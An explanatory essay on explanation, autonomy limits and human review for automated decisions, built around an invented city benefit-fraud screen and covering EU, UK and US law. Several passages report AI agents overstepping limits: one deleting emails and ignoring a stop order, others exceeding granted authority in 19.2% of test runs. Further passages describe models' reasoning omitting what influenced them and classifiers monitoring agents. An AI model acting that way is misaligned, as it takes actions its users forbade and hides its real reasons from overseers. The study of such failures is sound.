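Explanations help more when they make an answer easy to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 731 people who solved mazes with AI help. On hard mazes, explanations that made checking much easier reduced reliance on wrong answers. Explanations made little difference on easy mazes, which people could check anyway.

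*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers from a language model. People relied less on incorrect answers when the response included sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations increased people's confidence in a model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

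This suggests that a link to the payroll entry would help the city's caseworkers more than a chart of Shapley values, because they can open the entry and see two months' wages in one payment, while the chart gives them nothing to check. These experiments mostly concern people who use a system's advice. Studies of whether explanations help affected people win justified appeals are much rarer, so the benefit to claimants is supported more by argument than by evidence.

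### The stated reasoning of language models

An AI agent's written reasoning may omit what influenced its decision, even when the prose is fluent, so pasting it into the decision letter as an explanation is risky. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, which is a concern given Steyvers's finding about length.

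Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful explanations without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. The rate of unfaithful answers was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore looks nearly perfect on this test but unreliable on the one with planted hints, probably because a planted hint can influence an answer without the model having to write it down.

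*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defends written reasoning on related grounds. It argues that when a task is too hard for a model to solve without writing out intermediate steps, the text has to contain much of the real computation. A model can compare two income figures without writing out steps, so a benefit agent's stated reasons might be least dependable in the routine cases a city would most like to automate.

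These models are all old by late-2026 standards, so the percentages don't describe current systems, but the method still applies. Before using an agent's reasons in a letter, the city could remove the address change from copies of past claims, run the agent several times on each version, and check whether the decisions changed in cases where the stated reasons never mentioned an address.

### Simple models instead of later explanations

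In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should avoid these problems by using interpretable models, such as a short list of rules or a points table, which need no separate explanation. Rudin argues that a simplified explanation of a complex model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful data. On records from Florida, three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used.

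This argument is strong in the case of a benefit screen, whose inputs are mostly ordinary facts such as income and address. Suppose a points table flagged 68% of fraudulent claims instead of 70%, and the same 2% of honest ones. The city would miss 40 more frauds a year, but anyone whose payment stopped could recalculate the score by hand, and a caseworker could do the same over the telephone. The supplier of a more complex model should have to show, using the city's own claims, that the model performs well enough to justify losing the ability to recalculate scores by hand.

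Simplicity doesn't guarantee that people will spot errors, however. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Participants who could see the workings of a two-feature model were better at predicting its output. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes on unusual flats, apparently because the extra information distracted them.

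The four-row table in the invented claim is a fully interpretable model, yet the Shapley values and the counterfactuals still point to different appeals. An interpretable model removes doubt about whether an explanation is faithful, but someone still has to decide which question to answer in the letter and whether an address change should count. A points table is also impractical for reading medical scans or long case notes, although a complex model could extract facts from the notes and leave the decision to simple rules.

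Fraud investigators worry that people who know the rules can evade them. Some people would stop reporting moves if they knew that a new address added points. Income from payroll records is harder to hide because the employer supplies it. The city could reduce the risk by explaining individual decisions without publishing the whole table, though anyone who collected enough letters could work out most of it.

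### The right to an explanation in the EU

In CK's case (C-203/22), the Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. The organisation must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form, so that people can understand which of their data it used. Handing over a formula or describing every step does not satisfy this duty, and the complexity of the system does not excuse the organisation from it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how much the result would have changed with different data, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

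The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. If the profile behind the refusal differed from the result that CK received, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference. The court also required companies to submit trade secret claims to an authority or a judge, who decides how much the person may see. It ruled out an Austrian provision that denied access, as a rule, whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

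The court said the purpose of the explanation is to let people state their view and contest the decision. But the GDPR guarantees the right to contest only for decisions based on a contract or consent. Where legislation authorises the automated decision, as it probably would for a benefit screen, that legislation must provide its own safeguards. The city's claimant could therefore get a good explanation under EU law but depend on national law for an appeal.

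Enforcement of the right has also been slow. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give a proper explanation, more than five years before the judgment in Luxembourg. Enforcement may have become faster since then. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the judgment and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, gives borrowers stronger rights. According to SmarterArticles, it covers any credit assessment that involves automated processing, and it lets consumers request a clear explanation, human intervention and a review that can change the decision.

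Article 86 of the AI Act covers more kinds of decision but gives the affected person less. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it matters most when a person makes the final decision with a system's help. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, but the article creates no right to have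 a decision changed.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. According to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, and the postponement to December 2027 covers only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it already applies. But the postponed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, and a deployer could argue that until those rules apply, there is no high-risk system to explain. The city could also argue for delay, because its screen is already in use and may not come under the Act until 2030.

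### Refusals of credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, have required American lenders that refuse credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or an opportunity to request them. A lender cannot give the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score as the reason. The reasons must be factors that the lender considered or scored, but the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

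If the invented claim were a loan application, a notice listing the income mismatch and the recent change of address would probably comply, but the applicant would not learn from it that correcting either one would have been enough.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, applied these rules to AI in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It stated that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if the lender then cannot give specific and accurate reasons. It warned in a footnote that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation.

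The bureau withdrew this circular and dozens of other guidance documents in a notice in the Federal Register (2025) on 12 May 2025. In the notice, it gave general reasons, including a wish to reduce compliance burdens, and did not specifically dispute the circular's reading of the law. The Act and Regulation B are still in force, so lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons. However, the bureau also announced in the notice that it would limit its own enforcement to what statutes require.

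A new rule in April 2026 weakened parts of Regulation B other than the duty to give reasons. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center, describes changes to the provisions on discrimination enforcement, the discouragement of applicants and special lending programmes. Two organisations sued over the rule in October, and the group's lawyers are among those representing them, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

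Other rules help applicants find mistakes in the data. When a consumer report contributes to a refusal, the lender must identify the company that supplied it, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) explains that from 1 January 2027 a Colorado law will go further, requiring banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or an account, and to give them a way to correct errors. For someone whose building the council had renumbered, seeing and correcting the data would probably be more useful than a ranking of factors.

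### A perfect explanation with no appeal

Some organisations treat explainability as governance, but an explanation alone does not give a person a way to correct a decision. In the invented case, suppose the city sends the claimant the four-row table, both counterfactuals and the records behind them, all faithful and easy to understand. The claimant sees at once that the address never changed, but cannot appeal, get an official to reopen the case or have the address record corrected.

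The payment stays stopped, as it would have without the letter. The explanation meets the information condition but leaves the claimant with no one who has the authority to act.

Now suppose the city offers an appeal but no explanation. An official will look at the claim afresh within three days and can restore the payment. Claimants would have to guess what to send, but at least some would get their money back. If the city also explained its decision, the claimant would know that the tenancy agreement was enough. An explanation can make an appeal much more effective, but it can't replace one.

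The city may still owe people reasons for their own sake, just as a supreme court gives reasons to losing parties who cannot appeal further. But that duty requires the city to justify its decision as well as state the cause. A claimant who learns that an address change contributed 0.25 to a score may still not know why the city thinks it fair to stop someone's rent money over it. The supreme court also gives its reasons after the losing party has had a hearing, which this claimant has not had.

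The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives a more practical defence in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). People need to understand an institution's rules to plan their lives around them and to speak up for their own interests, an ability Vredenburgh calls "informed self-advocacy". This is a good reason to explain systems even to people who haven't lost anything yet, though speaking up is worth much less if nobody has to listen.

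A duty to explain can also deter, as record-keeping can. American courts have long held that lenders who know they must explain their decisions will be less inclined to discriminate. The CFPB went further, reading the law to bar lenders from using an algorithm at all if they could not give accurate reasons for its decisions. The city could adopt a similar rule and stop a payment only after an official has written down why the facts of the claim justify stopping it. If an official looked into the two flags and found a renumbered building and a new job, there would be no such reason to record, and the payment would continue.

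## Limits on what a system may do without a person

If an official had to write down a reason before any payment could be stopped, only the autonomy of the city's screen would change. The screen could no longer stop a payment by itself, but it would still score every claim and let unflagged payments continue, with the same model, data and error rates.

### Autonomy, capability and accuracy

A system's autonomy is the set of decisions it can complete without a person. Capability is what the system could do if nothing prevented it, and accuracy is how often it is right. The city's screen has very little capability and is wrong about most of the people it flags, yet it stops payments without a person's approval. A developer can also make a highly capable agent ask before every step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate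 from capability. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes it as a characteristic of a deployment, because the same model may run unsupervised in one company and need approval for each action in another.

A supplier may ask for more autonomy for a system because its model has improved. A better test result is relevant, but it may not apply to the conditions in which the system now works. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that an organisation has tested and approved under certain assumptions about the market. In a severe disruption, the agent is as capable as it was the day before, but the evidence that justified its authority no longer applies. Shajari's design would then reduce the agent's trading limits, make it ask for approval or restrict it to giving advice.

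### Levels and labels

Engineers have ranked automation by levels since the 1970s. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied remotely controlled submarines and their mechanical arms, and led to a ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it, and at level 7 the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards. At level 10 the computer decides and acts without any human involvement.

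A single scale can't describe a system that automates some stages of a decision and leaves others to people. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. The city could keep the first two fully automatic, so software would still compare payroll records with claims, but a caseworker would decide whether to stop a payment.

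Recent scales for AI agents usually focus on the user's role. Feng and colleagues propose five levels, which a benefit office might apply as follows.

| Level | User's role | What a benefit agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Fetch a payroll record when a caseworker asks for it |
| 2 | Collaborator | Check the income while the caseworker checks the address |
| 3 | Consultant | Lead the investigation and ask for the caseworker's views |
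| 4 | Approver | Prepare everything and ask only for approval to stop the payment |
| 5 | Observer | Stop the payment, while the caseworker can watch or switch the agent off |

Other scales use the same words and numbers differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several. In one, "collaborator" is level 3 and refers to the AI, whereas in Feng's it is level 2 and refers to the user. A contract for a "level 3" agent would therefore need to name the scale.

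A more basic problem is that some sets of permissions cannot be ranked. Suppose one agent may pay refunds but not close accounts, and another may do the reverse. Neither has more autonomy, so a single number would not show what each can do. Shajari therefore describes authority in several dimensions and allows for changes that widen one while narrowing another.

Even a precise autonomy label does not restrict a system unless something enforces it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an AI agent to a real email account and told it to suggest deletions but not to act without approval, a clear limit at about level 4. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the instruction appears to have been lost when the software condensed a large inbox to fit the model's working memory. The agent began deleting messages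 and continued after Yue told it to stop. The limit existed only as text that the model was supposed to follow. If the email account had blocked deletions by the agent, the messages would have been kept whether or not the model still had the instruction.

SmarterArticles also reports an October 2026 study from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon. In thousands of test runs, agents exceeded the authority their users had given them 19.2% of the time. The limits in those tests were stated but not enforced.

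Labels can have an effect if other rules depend on them. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses Feng's levels to help decide how strict an organisation's controls on an agent should be, and points to the levels of driving automation as a scale that regulation has built on. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could test agents and certify the highest level at which each may operate. A change to an agent's tools or surroundings could invalidate its certificate. A certificate would help a city choose a supplier, but it would restrain the agent only if the city's systems prevented the agent from running above its certified level.

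### Abstaining on uncertain cases

A system abstains when it passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. The city can work out when the screen should do so by comparing two costs. Suppose that a wrongful stop costs €600 in late fees, borrowing and appeal work, that a review costs €15, and that reviews are accurate. If p is the probability that a flag is wrong, then stopping the payment without a review costs 600p on average. The screen should act alone only if

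600p < 15, or p < 0.025

The limit is the cost of a review divided by the cost of the mistake it prevents. At present 58.3% of flags are wrong, so an automatic stop saves a €15 review but causes an average of about €350 in expected harm. Over a year, wrongful stops cost €1,176,000, while reviewing all 3,360 flags would cost €50,400.

The flags behind those averages might include a group that is nearly always right. To find one, the city needs calibrated scores, which match the observed frequency of fraud. For example, 90% of the claims that score 0.90 should be fraudulent. The city's scores clearly aren't calibrated, because if they were, at most 20% of the claims above 0.80 would be honest. The city would have to investigate its flagged claims and count the honest ones at each score. The results might look like this.

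| Score | Flags a year | Honest | Chance of error | Cost of stopping alone | Cost of reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 75% | €900,000 | €30,000 |
| 0.90 to 0.975 | 1,000 | 440 | 44% | €264,000 | €15,000 |
| Above 0.975 | 360 | 20 | 5.6% | €12,000 | €5,400 |

When the screen gives a score above 0.975, its chance of error is more than 5%, although the scores imply less than 2.5%. An official who trusted the scores would let the screen act alone in that range, but on these figures it should not stop any payment by itself. It could still let payments continue by itself, as it does with most claims.

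Calibration also needs more data than people tend to expect. Even if every claim in a sample were fraudulent, the city would need a sample of about 120 to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 2.5%. The result can also become outdated if the fraud rate changes. If fraud halved, the highest-scoring group would contain about 170 fraudulent claims instead of 340, and its chance of error would rise to nearly 11% with no change in the scores.

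The 2.5% limit depends heavily on the assumption that waiting for a review costs nothing. Suppose each review takes a week, during which the city pays €200 it can't recover on every fraudulent claim. A review then costs 15 + 200(1 − p), and the limit becomes 215/800, or 26.9%. The screen should now act alone on the highest-scoring group but still refer the other two. A same-day review would bring the limit back to 2.5%, so the city might do better to hire a second reviewer than to give the software more authority. Inaccurate reviews also raise the limit. If reviewers caught only half of the wrongful flags, the limit would double from 2.5% to 5%.

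Abstention can also help some groups more than others. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found that letting a model skip its least confident cases could raise average accuracy while widening the accuracy gap between groups. The city should therefore check calibration separately for groups such as the delivery riders with irregular pay.

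### Bounds on type, size and rate

Some limits don't depend on the system's confidence. The city could bar the screen from stopping any payment that covers rent, or let it withhold at most €50 a week without a caseworker. The cap in euros is easy to enforce because the payment software only has to compare two numbers. To enforce a limit on a type of action, such as stopping rent payments, the city also needs a way to recognise which payments cover rent.

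It can be hard to limit what an agent may do without a person when the agent writes its own commands. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second model, the classifier, checks risky actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A request to tidy up proposed code changes, for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Later versions also have a list of actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service.

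A rate limit restricts how often a system may act. The screen stops about 13 payments per working day, so the city might set a limit of 20 and send any further flags to caseworkers. Flags would exceed the limit by chance alone on about one day in 40. If a faulty payroll feed made nearly every claim look fraudulent, the screen would stop at most 100 payments a week instead of up to 1,900.

The American trading firm Knight Capital had no working limit of this kind on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that faulty software, while processing 212 customer orders, made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Staff could see that something was wrong, but the firm had no automatic control to cut off orders when its exposure passed a set amount. At that speed, an alarm is nearly useless if a person must find the fault before the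 orders stop.

### Automatic halts and the stock market

An automatic halt stops a system completely when a measure crosses a set level. Stock exchanges have the longest public experience with such halts, which they call circuit breakers. American exchanges introduced them after the Dow Jones fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987. Under the current rules, a halt depends on how far the S&P 500 has fallen from its previous close.

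| Fall in the index | Effect |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, if the fall comes before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, under the same condition |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day |

The index fell to the first level on four days in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. The halts operated as designed, and the index never reached the second level, although it closed 12% down on 16 March. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm. The finding is encouraging, but the group was partly judging its own members' rules, and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without a halt.

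The main argument against circuit breakers is that traders who fear a halt may sell early, which pushes prices towards the trigger. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) showed this in a model, and *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, reached a similar result. China's experience in January 2016 looks like an example. Its new rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after 7%. The market reached both levels on the first day and again three days later, this time within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rules that evening. The two levels were so close that anyone who still held shares after the first halt had good reason to sell before the second. Chinese shares were also falling for other reasons, so the rules probably explain only part of the rush to sell.

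Fraudsters might exploit a halt in the city's screen, though honest claimants can't rush to act before one. If the city paid every claim unchecked during a halt, a gang could file a few hundred obviously false claims to trigger one and then submit the ones it wanted paid. Flags should therefore go to caseworkers during a halt.

Claude Code also stops the agent automatically if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A person then has to approve the agent's actions, and if no user is present, the software ends the run. A single block may be a false alarm, and the agent can usually find a safer route, but repeated blocks suggest that it keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want.

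### Permissions that expire and shrink

Most permissions last until someone remembers to withdraw them, but they can be set to expire instead. The city could authorise the screen to stop payments, with that authority expiring every 90 days unless the head of the benefits department renewed it after looking at recent error rates. If it expired, flags would go to caseworkers.

Approvals for single actions can go out of date as well. Shajari describes a trading order that an agent's software approves and places in a queue. Before the order goes out, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit. Each approval carries the version number of the authority under which the software issued it, say 41, and the reduction raises the current number to 42. Because the numbers differ, the last checkpoint rejects the order before it reaches the market. The mechanism worked in tests with a simulated broker,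 but the tests covered only trading. In the city, a stop approved on Friday would need fresh approval on Monday if the department had tightened the rules over the weekend.

Authority becomes harder to follow when agents pass work to one another. Suppose a caseworker asks an agent to investigate a claim, and the agent gives part of the job to a sub-agent that also works for the address registry. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that the chain should have only the permissions that all its members share. If Kᵢ is the set of unexpired permissions of member i, the authority of a chain with members 0 to n is

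K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

| Permission | Caseworker | Agent | Sub-agent | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read payroll records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write to the claimant | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Withhold a payment | Up to €500 | Up to €200 | Up to €300 | Up to €200 |
| Change an address | No | No | Yes | No |
| Expires at | 5 p.m. | 4 p.m. | 6 p.m. | 4 p.m. |

The caseworker can't change addresses, so the sub-agent can't change them through this chain, even though it can in its other job. Adding another member to the chain can reduce the chain's authority but never increase it. An attacker who took over the sub-agent through this chain would be limited to what the last column allows. Tallam's test software enforced the rule in every trial, as expected for such a simple operation, but it has not yet been tested on a benchmark with live agents.

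The intersection shows what the chain may do, but not whether the caseworker wanted it done. Anthropic found that a sub-agent's instructions look fully authorised to the sub-agent because the delegating agent appears in the user's place. Claude Code's classifier therefore checks a task when the main agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with the person's request.

### How much autonomy people grant

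People who use agents tend to give them more freedom over time. Anthropic's February 2026 study covered Claude Code sessions and nearly a million actions by other companies' agents. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to watch the agent and step in rather than approve actions in advance. The longest uninterrupted runs nearly doubled in three months to over 45 minutes, although half of all runs lasted less than about 45 seconds.

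Among the other companies' agents, 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic used a model to make these judgements and warns that the model tended to overestimate human involvement. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, so people were involved less often where mistakes were probably hardest to spot.

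Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests to run a command, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier account. They reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits before starting work. A quarter of sessions begin with permission checks turned off. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and inserted one clearly dangerous command into each session. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

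The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval. But he notes that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm, a limit that holds even when the classifier makes a mistake.

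Developers also set limits before work starts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one large technology company. These developers controlled agents in advance, planned with them, watched them work and checked the results, aiming for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Organisations appear less careful. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human approval, but only 49% can audit everything their agents do.

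### Speed, small steps and commercial pressure

Limits slow decisions down and can make them less consistent, because software applies the same threshold to everyone at any hour, whereas two caseworkers may treat the same payslip differently. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes than those who don't, though this may be because keener users adopted it first. The company also argues that laws requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily improving safety, and the 97% approval rate supports that view.

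This is a good argument against indiscriminate limits, but a weaker one against a limit set by comparing harms, because the comparison already includes the harm from delay. Consistency isn't always a benefit either, since the screen makes the same mistake about every worker who receives double pay in March.

A system's actions can also add up to something nobody would have permitted, even when each one is within its limit. Marín and Chaudhary give the example of five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination. Each looks normal, but together they suggest someone splitting up a large sum to avoid a reporting rule. In the city, a system that may withhold €50 without approval could do so 12 times and take €600 from one household. A cumulative cap, such as €100 per claimant per month, would prevent this. The city has to count by claimant rather than by agent, or three agents could each withhold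 €100 from the same person.

Cumulative caps don't catch every harmful combination of actions. Tallam's example is an agent that reads a confidential file and later sends a message outside the company. Each action may be allowed on its own, but the agent should not send the message after reading the file, so the software has to keep track of what the agent did earlier in the session. Someone also has to think of the dangerous combination in advance. A cumulative cap can limit the damage from combinations nobody foresaw, but only if the damage can be counted.

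Limits also tend to loosen, because people notice their inconvenience every day and their benefits only occasionally. Nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its plans. The company earns money from agents that work for longer, so outsiders have reason to examine the decision closely. By its own figures, though, the new check caught most dangerous commands, while the old one caught few. Removing a person from a decision can make a limit stricter if that person was approving almost everything.

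To guard against gradual loosening, the city could combine Marín and Chaudhary's tighten-only rule with Shajari's design, which lets a system regain authority when new evidence justifies it, but never above a ceiling set by a responsible person. Software could tighten the screen's limits at any time, but loosening them would require a signed decision, recent calibration results and the agreement of someone whose budget doesn't benefit from faster stops. A department with a backlog would then have to show that the flags had become more reliable before it could let the screen stop payments on its own.

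## When human review changes decisions

Sending the city's flags to caseworkers helps claimants only if the caseworkers reject some of the mistaken flags. If they approve every payment stop, all 1,960 honest claimants still lose their payments, only a few days later.

### What a reviewer needs

In human review, a person examines a system's output and can change it. The review is meaningful if the reviewer can find good reasons for a different decision and put that decision into effect. To do this, the reviewer needs information, time, competence, independence and authority.

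| Condition | In the March claim | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The caseworker can open the payroll record and ask the employer about it | The caseworker sees a score of 0.83 and two buttons |
| Time | The caseworker can wait for the employer's answer | A quota allows two minutes a claim |
| Competence | The caseworker knows that employers sometimes pay two months' wages at once | The caseworker has heard only that the screen is right on 97.4% of claims |
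| Independence | The caseworker can form a view before seeing the score, and loses nothing by disagreeing with it | The manager treats every override as a mistake |
| Authority | The caseworker can keep the payment going | The caseworker can only add a note to the file |

Time is the easiest of these to check. Reviewing 3,360 flags a year at twenty minutes each takes 1,120 hours, well over half of one person's working time. If the city has budgeted 112 hours, it has planned for two-minute reviews, regardless of its policy on human oversight.

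Reviewers can easily lose their independence by accident. If caseworkers must write a reason to override the screen but can approve a stop with one click, they will tend to approve when tired. The city could ask for a short reason for either decision.

The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September 2026 that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". It wanted reviewers to have enough information and independence to form a view not simply shaped by the system's output. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) quotes this passage and adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act in the time available.

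### Uber's deactivated drivers

According to the Dutch data protection authority, between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software could cut off a driver's income without anyone at the company looking at the case. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, summarises the authority's decision in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026). The authority found that the software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and made the deactivation permanent if the ratings stayed low. The suspected frauds included taking unnecessary detours to inflate fares and accepting trips without intending to complete them, as Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

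In 2020 a French human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French regulator, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes the main finding as a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the decisions. It fined Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026, basing the amount on the company's 2025 turnover.

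Uber called the fine disproportionate and has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The company told Reuters that its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivations, which contradicts the authority's finding about low ratings. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports Uber's position slightly differently, quoting the company as saying it "no longer" deactivated accounts permanently through software alone. The EDPB notes that Uber has stopped the violations.

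Uber deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, which would make the fine about €6.5 million a driver. That low count is Uber's best argument about the size of the fine, but it covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, and leaves out everyone the software suspended on suspicion of fraud. Even a brief suspension can be serious for someone who pays rent from weekly fares. Uber could reasonably want to block an account immediately during a fraud, but a person could then have checked the case within hours.

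Adding a human reviewer would not necessarily have been enough. In a separate case, brought by drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud, Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal concluded that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic.

### When the law counts a person

Courts and legislators have had to decide how much a person must contribute before a decision no longer counts as automated. The most important European ruling is the SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of 7 December 2023. A German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit bureau. The applicant asked how the score was calculated. SCHUFA described its general method but withheld the weights as a trade secret, arguing that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

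The Court of Justice disagreed. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan in almost every case when the score is too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would lack protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the bureau would have no duty to. The court therefore treated the score itself as the decision when lenders draw strongly on it, even if the lender formally issues the refusal. If the city's caseworkers approved nearly every flag, a claimant could argue on the same reasoning that the supplier's software had made the decision.

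In the United Kingdom, Article 22A treats a significant decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling led to the decision. Article 22B largely bars solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, unless the person has explicitly consented or a narrow legal exception applies. For other solely automated decisions, Article 22C requires safeguards that inform people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Article 22D lets the government specify in regulations what counts as meaningful involvement.

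These articles are more permissive than the one they replaced, which allowed such decisions only with explicit consent, for a contract or under specific legislation. They also rely heavily on review after the decision. If a claim involved no sensitive data, a British city could let its screening system stop payments automatically and offer human review afterwards to anyone who asked. Many benefit claims involve health data, so Article 22B may protect claimants more than Article 22C does.

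Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For certain biometric identification systems, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention time or independence, although a court might read them into "support". The EU has postponed both articles to December 2027.

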